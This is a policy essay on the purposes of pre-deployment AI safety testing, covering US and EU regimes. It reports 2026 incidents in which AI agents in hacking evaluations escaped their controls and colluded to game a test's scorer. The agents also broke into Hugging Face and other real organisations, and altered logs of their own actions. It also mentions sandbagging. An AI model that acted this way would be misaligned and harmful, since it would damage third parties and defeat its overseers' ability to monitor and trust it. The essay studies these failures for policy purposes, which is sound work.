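# What regulatory evaluation of AI models is for: setting the objective of pre-deployment safety testing

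## What pre-deployment testing is and why its purpose is disputed

Pre-deployment testing means examining an advanced AI model before its developer offers it to people outside the company. Developers do most of the testing themselves. They also hire outside firms, and government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom test models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Much of the testing checks whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, such as through cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on the results, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

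### One evaluation from start to finish

An *evaluation* is a single structured test of a model. *Declare and Justify*, a 2024 paper by Barnett and Thiergart, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the usual steps. Evaluators name a way the model could cause harm, design a task that stands in for the harmful act, and try to get the model to complete the task. If the model succeeds, some action follows.

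Suppose the threat that worries evaluators is that a person with no hacking skill could use a model to break into a hospital's computers. They cannot test this directly without attacking a hospital, so they build a *proxy task*, in which the model must fetch a hidden file from a practice network that has the sort of weaknesses hospital networks have and no internet connection. They give the model the tools an attacker would use and let it try 50 times. It succeeds 12 times, or 24 percent. Before the test, the developer had set a written *threshold* of 20 percent, at or above which the model would count as having a dangerous level of hacking ability. The model's score is above the threshold, so someone at the developer, perhaps a safety committee, now has to decide whether to hold the model back, release it with extra protections, or release it as it is.

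The test result can be misleading for several reasons. The practice network may leave out a route into real hospitals that the model could have used. The evaluators may also have put too little effort into *elicitation*, which means bringing out everything a model can do. With one attempt and no tools, the same model might have fetched nothing, and the evaluators would have cleared a model that a more patient attacker could use. Bengio and colleagues add that models in some experiments have scored below their real ability, a pattern researchers call sandbagging, and that models now more often distinguish a test from ordinary use. Chance also affects the score. Twelve successes in 50 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 14 to 37 percent (at 95 percent confidence, if the attempts are independent), so this score does not settle whether the model is above or below the 20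 percent line.

Barnett and Thiergart are most concerned about what people infer from a low score. If evaluators cannot get a model to do well on the proxy task, they infer that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is therefore safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to defend that inference for misuse by people, provided the evaluators understand the threat as well as an attacker would and have fuller access to the model than the public gets. They see no clear way to defend it at present for a model acting on its own, because such a model might find a route to harm that no human had thought of and that does not require the skill in the proxy task.

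### Models, systems, safeguards and behaviour

The hospital test used a *model*, the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. Customers usually use a *system*, which combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks dangerous answers. A filter is one kind of *safeguard*, a measure that limits harmful use or behaviour. Other safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests and watching accounts for signs of misuse. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting the model to do what the safeguards should prevent.

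Because of this difference, two competent teams can test "the same AI" and report very different results. A team that uses the chat window may see only refusals and learn little about what the model could do for someone with a jailbreak. Testing the bare model shows what it can do, but not how hard the filter is to bypass.

Evaluators also distinguish a model's *capability*, what it can do when someone tries hard to get it to, from its *propensity*, what it tends to do unprompted or under ordinary instructions. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* recounts how, in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked real business and government websites while evaluators were testing their ability to hack. The evaluators were measuring a capability, but people were alarmed by the agents' conduct, which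 a success rate on hacking tasks does not describe.

Those attacks did not require a customer, so it matters whether a test is meant to protect against the dangers of *deploying* a model (offering it to outsiders) or of *operating* it at all. According to Barnett and Thiergart, developers already accept that some systems may be unsafe even to create, because a thief could take a poorly secured model and a sufficiently capable one could break out of the computers meant to contain it. Both dangers arise before a test scheduled for the week before release.

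### Who tests, and with what access

The developer knows the most about its model. Its staff know what data went into the model and what problems came up in training, and they can run versions that the public never gets. Outsiders usually lack this information, some of which companies withhold for reasons such as protecting trade secrets. The developer also has the most to lose from a bad result, since it can lose customers to a less careful rival if more testing delays the release.

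Outside evaluators give a second opinion on a model, but they normally work under contract to the company whose model they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two 2026 laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the grade they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool that hires the evaluators, an idea the developer Anthropic has endorsed. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking for, among other things, full editorial control over their findings and the same access as a company's own safety employees.

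Government institutes do not depend on developers for fees, but they do depend on them for access to models. The American institute, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), developers often give CAISI models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, and CAISI can test in classified settings. This access helps an institute study what a model can do, but it does not show whether the product customers will use is safe unless the institute also tests the finished system.

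CAISI's British counterpart, UK AISI, has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documentation for models they released in 2026 lists several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Neither institute has the power to stop a release, but UK AISI still appears to have more influence within its government, partly because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

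### Measurement, question and decision

The phrase "the model passed its safety tests" combines a measurement, a question and a decision. The MOT, a yearly test that most cars over a few years old must pass in the United Kingdom, illustrates the difference. The tester checks listed items such as brakes, tyres and lights. The depth of a tyre's tread in millimetres is a *measurement*. The *question* is whether the car meets the legal minimum on the listed items on the day of the test. The *decision* is whether the owner may keep driving it on public roads.

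All three are public before the car reaches the garage. The British government's guide for drivers, *Getting an MOT*, explains that a "dangerous" or "major" problem fails the car while a "minor" one is only listed for monitoring, that the owner can appeal, and that driving a car that failed for a dangerous fault can bring a fine of up to £2,500. In Northern Ireland, nidirect's *The MOT certificate* says that a certificate relates only to the condition of the testable items at the time of the test, and that drivers should not take it as evidence of the car's general mechanical condition or of its state on any other day. An MOT can be useful without promising a safe journey, because drivers know what the tester checked and what happens if the car fails.

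In the hospital example, 12 of 50 attempts succeeded, or 24 percent. This result helps show only whether the model could help an unskilled attacker, and its accuracy depends on how closely the practice network resembles a hospital's. Because the evaluators ran the model without its filter, the result cannot show whether the finished chat product is safe to sell or confirm a claim by the developer that the filter stops nearly all hacking requests. Reading "24 percent" as an answer to either of those questions is a mistake that improving the test would not fix.

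The decision also needs to be considered separately, because the same evidence can support different decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies tested new models, could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. A more cautious company could have looked at the same results and waited. The choice between releasing and waiting depends on a judgment about how much doubt is tolerable and how far to trust the safeguards, which test results alone cannot settle.

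NIST has begun to write this order of work into guidance. According to comments by researchers at Princeton University, evaluators following NIST's draft on automated tests of language models would first define their objectives and then select benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that meet them. The researchers argue that accuracy alone is too narrow an objective and that evaluators should also aim to measure reliability. The field does not yet have anything like the MOT's list. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

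### From voluntary agreements to the US programme of 2026

Government testing of AI models in the United States began as an offer to help developers make them safer. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The institute, working with its British partner, planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mission of competitiveness and national security. Its core work of testing models for cyber, biological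 and chemical risks stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and all five major American developers were taking part. NIST now gave the purposes as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements, and keeping the government informed about AI capabilities and the state of international competition.

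The consensus did not last the summer. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted that the agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models. Executive Order 14409 then set up a classified test of hacking ability, with up to 30 days of early government access to models that cross its threshold, according to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and the centre had little influence when the government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Transformer. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing hacking ability in August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, but CBS News' *White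 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the text was still not public in September. By November the centre had been renamed again, to CAISSI, and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics fear that politics will now influence the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it attention and money.

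### The same demand for different reasons

Roughly three in four Californians said in a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey, cited by Jefferson Public Radio, that the government should require testing of advanced AI models before release. But a requirement to test leaves open what the tests are for and what should happen to a model that does badly.

Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop if evaluations reveal unacceptable danger, or if the developer cannot justify the assumptions behind a reassuring result. CAISI's agreements are much less demanding. They give officials advance knowledge of new models and give developers a chance to fix problems, but nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings. Bauer-Kahan worries that a company may test mainly to reassure the public, without looking hard for problems, and thinks strong legal requirements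 would prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expects legal requirements to have their own drawback, because organisations that test to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum required.

These people could all agree that developers must test their models and still disagree about what the tests are for. An official who wants early warning could call the hospital evaluation a success as soon as the score came in, since hospitals would have time to repair their networks. Someone who wants testing to act as a brake would wait to see whether a score above the threshold stopped anything. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy the finished chat product would learn almost nothing from the score, because nobody had tested the product.

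## The questions a testing regime can be asked to answer

The official, the advocate of a brake and the hospital manager want a test to answer different questions. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) blame many current confusions about benchmarks and capabilities on people treating different objectives as interchangeable. They write that a developer who wants to know whether an update broke something looks for a sudden drop in the score, while a customer choosing between models looks at the ranking. Neither the drop nor the ranking shows whether a model is dangerous. Lawmakers often leave the objective of testing open. El Filali and Bedar say the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them but gives little guidance on what an evaluation should contain.

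A government that wants testing to protect the public can choose from at least six questions for the tests to answer. Each question requires different evidence, and its answer helps different people make a different decision.

| Question | What counts as an answer | Who needs it | Decision it serves | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: does the model have a dangerous ability? | Results of determined attempts to bring the ability out, with filters off | The developer's safety staff; security agencies | How strong the safeguards and security must be | Whether the finished product is safe; what the model does unprompted |
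| Deployment: is it safe to offer, with its safeguards, to these users? | Results of attacks on the finished product by testers acting as its users might | The developer's release committee; regulators; business customers | Whether to release, restrict or delay | Dangers inside the developer; other groups of users |
| Operation: is it safe to run at all? | Evidence about the model's conduct, the barriers around it and the people watching it | The developer's heads of research and security; anyone whose computers the model could reach | Whether to go on training, testing and using it, and under what controls | Whether customers could misuse the product |
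| Claims: are the developer's safety claims true? | Independent checks of each claim, on the version of the model that the claim describes | Customers; investors; the public | Whether to rely on the developer's word | Dangers about which the developer claimed nothing |
| Process: did the developer follow its own or the legal process? | Dated records of what staff did, set against the written rules | Regulators; the company's board | Whether to correct or penalise the developer | Whether the rules were good enough |
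| Preparedness: what should defenders and government prepare for? | An estimate of what attackers will be able to do, and how soon | Hospitals, banks, software makers and security agencies | What to repair first | Whether the developer should release this model |

A capability result helps answer several of the other questions. Without it, a developer cannot tell how strong a filter to build or how securely to store the model. But it does not replace any of the other answers, as a hypothetical case shows.

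### One model, six answers

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Larch that is unusually good at hacking. With its filter off, Larch broke into 32 of 40 practice networks, or 80 percent, which exceeds the developer's 50 percent threshold for dangerous hacking ability. Customers will use Larch with the filter on, and staff will monitor their accounts for misuse. The company's own engineers have worked with Larch for two months without the filter. Their copy has internet access, and nobody reads its activity logs until the end of each week.

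The answer to the capability question is yes, because Larch has a dangerous ability. Testers could establish this only because the developer let them switch off the filter and make as many attempts as they needed. Outsiders who test a released product often face query limits, which can leave them with too few results to support a conclusion, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

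To answer the deployment question, testers attack the finished product. They send it 1,000 requests for help with a break-in, many of them using known jailbreaks, and get useful help twice. The release committee might reasonably decide Larch is safe enough for the general public, depending on the risk limit it set beforehand. It might present its reasons in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That decision would not cover a security company that wants Larch with a weaker filter, because testers never attacked that version.

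The engineers' copy of Larch, however, is not safe to operate as it is currently set up. It can break into most of the practice networks, it can reach real ones, and up to a week could pass before anyone noticed that it had. The two failures in 1,000 don't measure this risk, because the filter that produced that result is not running on this copy. The copy might be safe to operate if the internet connection were removed and someone read the records as they came in.

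The developer has published claims that Larch's safeguards stop at least 99 percent of requests for help with hacking and that the same safeguards protect Larch wherever it runs. An outside evaluator confirms the first claim but finds that the second is false. To find this out, the evaluator had to learn how the company used Larch internally. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators typically get days rather than weeks with a model, and that the information they get about it is limited and often unverifiable. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

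An auditor checking process would find that the developer complied fully with its written policy. The policy requires an outside test of the product before release, and that test took place on time. But the policy has no rules about internal use, which is the company's riskiest practice. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would address this gap by pairing a yearly audit of whether large developers follow their safety frameworks with a separate assessment, for the very largest, of whether those frameworks are adequate.

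Finally, defenders should prepare for attackers with Larch's abilities even if the developer never releases it, because other companies will probably build something similar. OpenAI predicted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many models built elsewhere, including open-source ones, would soon match its own at finding and exploiting security weaknesses. A hospital reading Larch's results would want to know which weaknesses the model found most easily, and would have little use for a pass mark.

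So the developer could announce that Larch had passed its safety tests while a critic announced that it had failed them, and both would be quoting the same file accurately. Either announcement would be informative only if the person making it specified which question the tests answered. Readers can use a statement such as "Outside testers found the public product safe enough for general release", which does not imply that anyone has examined the engineers' copy.

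One regime can pursue several of these questions, but work on one helps little in answering another. An institute that gets a model for five days might spend them measuring what Larch can do with its filter off or attacking the filter, and would probably do both badly if it tried to do both. It would need different staff, and access to the company's network, to find out how the engineers used Larch. If the law only requires the institute to "test for safety", its staff will have to choose the question themselves, and they may well choose whichever is easiest to answer with the access they have.

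### Deploying a model and operating one

Operating a model includes running it in training, in testing, in the company's own daily work and for customers. Every deployed model was in operation for months before deployment, and some models are operated but never deployed because the developer built them for research.

With a deployed model, the main worry is usually that one of many strangers will misuse it, and refusals, filters and account monitoring exist to prevent that. With a model in internal use, the worries are that someone will steal it, that a staff member will misuse it, or that it will do damage by itself while carrying out a task. Filtering customers' requests does little about these. The useful protections are keeping the model on isolated computers, limiting what it can reach, and having people who can see what it is doing and stop it.

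Early AI policy mostly concerned deployment. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* criticised the EU's AI Act, the Biden administration's executive order and the British institute's strategy for this. Like Barnett and Thiergart, the article warns of theft, and it adds that a developer could accidentally release a dangerous model it had decided to keep in-house. The FRONTIER Act treats deployment and internal use as separate decisions, and would require large developers to explain how they use test results to make each one.

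Until 2026, the case for regulating how AI models are operated rested largely on arguments about what might happen. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit flaws in software. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without the filters that normally stop high-risk hacking, to estimate the models' maximum ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they got round the controls and looked for the answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold.

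The behaviour had begun two months earlier, in training. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 12 May an agent in a training run left a message for other agents that were supposed to be working separately, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission. One of OpenAI's teams saw some of this around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents' activity knocked out an internal service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

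Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords, other credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and continued there until 19 July, when an OpenAI alert finally led to a wider investigation. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. It restricted access to the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs.

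OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at the company on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test and that 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's product model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. Nearly all the rest came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

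The test itself contributed to the agents' behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to break the rules when they worked on very hard tasks and had a lot of time to think. The evaluators had set out to measure capability, but the test also showed the agents' propensity to break rules, which the evaluators had not prepared to observe or contain.

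### Anthropic's three incidents and the British case

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. The company published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of those runs, the earliest in April, Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

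All three incidents occurred during hacking exercises that Anthropic ran with an outside evaluator, Irregular. Claude was told to find hidden information on a practice network and that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems in the roughly one hour it was available. A research model broke into a third organisation's web application.

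Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure, since the models had received false information about where they were. That explanation is fairly persuasive for much of what happened, but less so for Opus 4.7, which recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs and carried on. The research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against drawing much from this comparison because the incidents were accidents, not a controlled experiment.

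Government testers have had an incident too. From 25 to 28 July, agents in a hacking evaluation at UK AISI took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes. They took 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute knew of no resulting harm and says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so they did not have to escape from anything. An outside evaluator that does this is also operating the model, so it has to answer the operation question for its own laboratory before it can safely answer any other question for the developer.

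These were probably not isolated cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, though most have had much less public scrutiny than the attack on Hugging Face.

### What a release test would have missed

If the United States had required every developer in spring 2026 to pass a government safety test before releasing a model, OpenAI would not have submitted the research model that did most of the damage, because it did not plan to release that model. GPT-5.6 Sol would have gone through the test, but it accounted for only about a twentieth of the agents' activity.

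Including research models would not have been enough if the test still came at the end of development. Agents were reaching the internet without permission in May, during training, when no release was expected. A tester who arrived the week before a launch would have been too late to help Hugging Face.

The test might also have produced a correct, reassuring result. OpenAI says the filters on its public products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise could fall to less than 1 percent of its usual level when they ran with the instructions and tools that customers get in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Anthropic similarly says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. These are the companies' own findings, and METR and Redwood's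 investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. If the companies are right, a good test of the finished product would have shown that it was safe in this respect, but the attack on Hugging Face would still have happened because the agents responsible were not running in the finished product.

Capability tests would have been more helpful if someone had used the results to decide how to run the models as well as whether to sell them. A high score on hacking tasks is a good reason to check that a skilled hacker couldn't break out of the test environment. Anthropic has drawn a similar lesson and now argues that test environments need the same security standards as any other system in which its models run, since developers test a model because they do not yet know what it can do.

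Nobody can fully test whether a model is safe to run without running it. But a developer can start with evidence that does not depend on the new model, such as how earlier versions behaved and whether the barriers withstand an attack by human experts, and then give the model more tools and access in stages. The evidence also has to cover the staff, because a test of the model alone would not show how they respond to an alert. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the people who received it let the evaluation continue.

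### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to keep the ability to cut off users' access to their systems and to shut the systems down. A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The department could then order the company to act, including by shutting the system down, and defying the order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day.

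Covered incidents include interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring system, pursuit of a goal the developer did not intend, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. These count only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a structured test, so a repeat of it apparently would not trigger the emergency powers, as Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* pointed out when the bill came out.

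There is some room for argument here. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the government's lawyers could argue that the environment stopped being controlled once the agents left it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the company's lawyers could argue that an ExploitGym run is structured testing wherever the agents went. The bill might cover the events of May more easily, because a training run is not obviously a test.

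It is also unclear how far the bill would cover models that a company uses only internally. The bill applies to companies that offer a covered system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) concludes that covered systems are those available to third parties. But the bill defines a covered system as one developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power, so if a company qualified through its products, the bill might also cover its research models that met that threshold. A company that had not yet sold anything would be exempt, however powerful its models were.

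The exclusion for testing has a sensible purpose. Evaluators regularly set up simulations in which a model has a chance to resist shutdown or hide what it is doing, to find out whether it will. If every such result were a reportable incident, the department would receive a large number of reports about simulated events, and companies would have a reason to run fewer tests. The drafters could avoid both problems by ending the exclusion when a test affects the computers of someone who did not agree to take part. As of late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu was hoping to pass it before the congressional session ended in early January.

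### The objection that internal rules cost too much

Regulators can have reasons to cover only deployment. A release has a known date, so a company can schedule a test before it. Internal use is continuous, and Anthropic searched only a part of it, the hacking evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet. If a company needed approval for each new use of an unreleased model, it would spend much of its time waiting. OpenAI said that even the controls it introduced for itself after the attack came "at the cost of research velocity".

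Strict rules on operation could also hinder safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran these tests without their usual filters because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. A law against running a powerful model without its public safeguards would therefore ban the kind of test developers use to learn how strong those safeguards need to be.

Enforcement may be the harder problem. A regulator can buy access to a released product and test it, but it cannot see what a company does on its own computers. It also cannot count on victims to report an attack. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself, but neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Even invited investigators see only part of what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood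 to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That left out the agents' behaviour in training and most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

Charnock and colleagues warn that inspectors with fuller access to a model could leak trade secrets or learn how to defeat its safeguards, and that developers would have to take staff away from other work to oversee them. They think companies could manage these risks with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms. That seems plausible for occasional inspections but much less so for constant supervision.

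These objections are convincing against a system in which companies need permission for each internal use of a model. They are weaker against general rules on isolation, record-keeping and incident reporting, which do not require anyone to wait for approval. OpenAI has since adopted some such rules voluntarily. It now bars its riskiest research from direct internet access, and it expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Making such rules compulsory would mainly burden companies that had not already adopted them.

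Good records also make enforcement easier. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. An outside inspector would be slower, and would not always know what to look for, but could check a sample of the same records without watching every run. METR wants companies to log incidents of this kind systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. The inspector would have to trust that the records were complete, which depends partly on preventing models from tampering with them. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents altered some logs of their own actions. Greenblatt reports that the investigators' transcripts came from other logs, which he and his colleagues did not see the agents succeed in changing.

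## What existing laws and government programmes test for

Several governments already test AI models or make developers test them, and what these tests should look for depends on their purpose. The laws and programmes usually state a purpose in a preamble or a politician's speech, and again, less directly, in the clauses that officials have to carry out. The preambles and speeches tend to promise safety, but the clauses often require tests of something narrower, such as a model's skill at hacking or a developer's compliance with its own policy.

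### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June 2026. Its opening section says that US policy is to promote "AI innovation and security". The government is to work with companies to modernise computer systems and protect them from attack, guard American intellectual property against theft, and build up the country's AI capabilities. The words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in the order.

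The test is in Section 3, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment". Section 3(a) tells a group of agencies to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, makes the determination after consulting other officials. NIST, the parent of CAISI, has only a consulting role.

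Section 3(b) sets out the voluntary steps that can follow. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and the two may choose those partners together. The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to selected organisations, which might happen well before the public release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model.

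Under the order, a high score for dangerous ability makes a model more useful to the government, whereas in many testing schemes it counts against release. Section 2 directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies can find weaknesses in software and distribute fixes. The benchmark identifies the models that defenders most need to know about, and early access gives defenders a head start on attackers. Of the six questions a regime can address, the order addresses those about capability and preparedness.

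The order would very likely cover Larch, the hypothetical model that broke into 80 percent of its practice networks. Its developer could lend it to the government for 30 days. Officials could use it to find weaknesses in hospital software, and the clearinghouse could send out the repairs. This would help hospitals, but the order does not require anyone to check whether Larch's filter withstands jailbreaks or whether the engineers' unmonitored copy is safe to run. If officials noticed a problem with either, the order would not require them to tell the developer or require the developer to fix it.

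The choice of benchmark also leaves out whole classes of model, such as one that is excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking. A research model that a company never meant to release could in principle receive the designation, since the order refers to models "under development", but it would have no release date from which to count back 30 days.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The service also sees the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office, had required leading developers to share safety test results with the government.

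The administration has been more demanding about the AI it uses itself. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told national security agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt "are designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", none of which the benchmark covers.

The order does not promise to certify anything, and some of the confusion comes from how others describe it. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, for example, summarised the order as seeking early access to models "for oversight". That word suggests that someone can demand changes, but Section 3 gives nobody that power.

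The disclaimer about licensing limits only Section 3, and Section 5 preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. The government could therefore keep the testing programme voluntary and still stop a particular model by other means, as it did when it required Anthropic to suspend access to one.

The public sees very little of this process. The benchmark is classified, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the voluntary framework under Section 3(b) was still unpublished in September. According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier agreements giving NIST access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not provide for public transparency either.

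### The European Union's duty on developers

The EU's AI Act requires more of developers than the American order does and covers a wider range of dangers. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, this currently means models that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them, "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). Those risks include serious effects on public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. Developers must also secure the models against theft or tampering and report serious incidents.

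Article 55 covers risks from developing a model, placing it on the market and using it. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". OpenAI's internal research model, which carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, would apparently fall outside the definition because the company never intended to release it. Regulators could reply that Article 55's reference to development would mean little if it never applied before a model was placed on the market. Even on that reading, the duty would more naturally cover a model being prepared for release than one the company never planned to release.

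The Act does not say how much systemic risk is acceptable. For that, developers can turn to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) opens with the aim of "a high level of protection of health, safety, and fundamental rights", alongside a better-functioning European market. The chapter also has two more modest, specific objectives, which are to help developers show that they comply with the Act and to help the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, assess whether they do.

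Even full adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, as the code itself states. Under Article 55, regulators will assume that a developer is obeying the Act only if it follows a European harmonised standard. Until such a standard is published, developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. CSET wrote that signing the code brings this "presumption of conformity", but Article 55 does not grant it for signing.

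In substance, the code comes closer than the other Western regimes to testing whether a model is safe to deploy and operate. A signatory must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. It must also identify any other risks that apply, work out scenarios in which each risk could cause harm, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must cover what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, and include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. The signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add protections and assess the model again.

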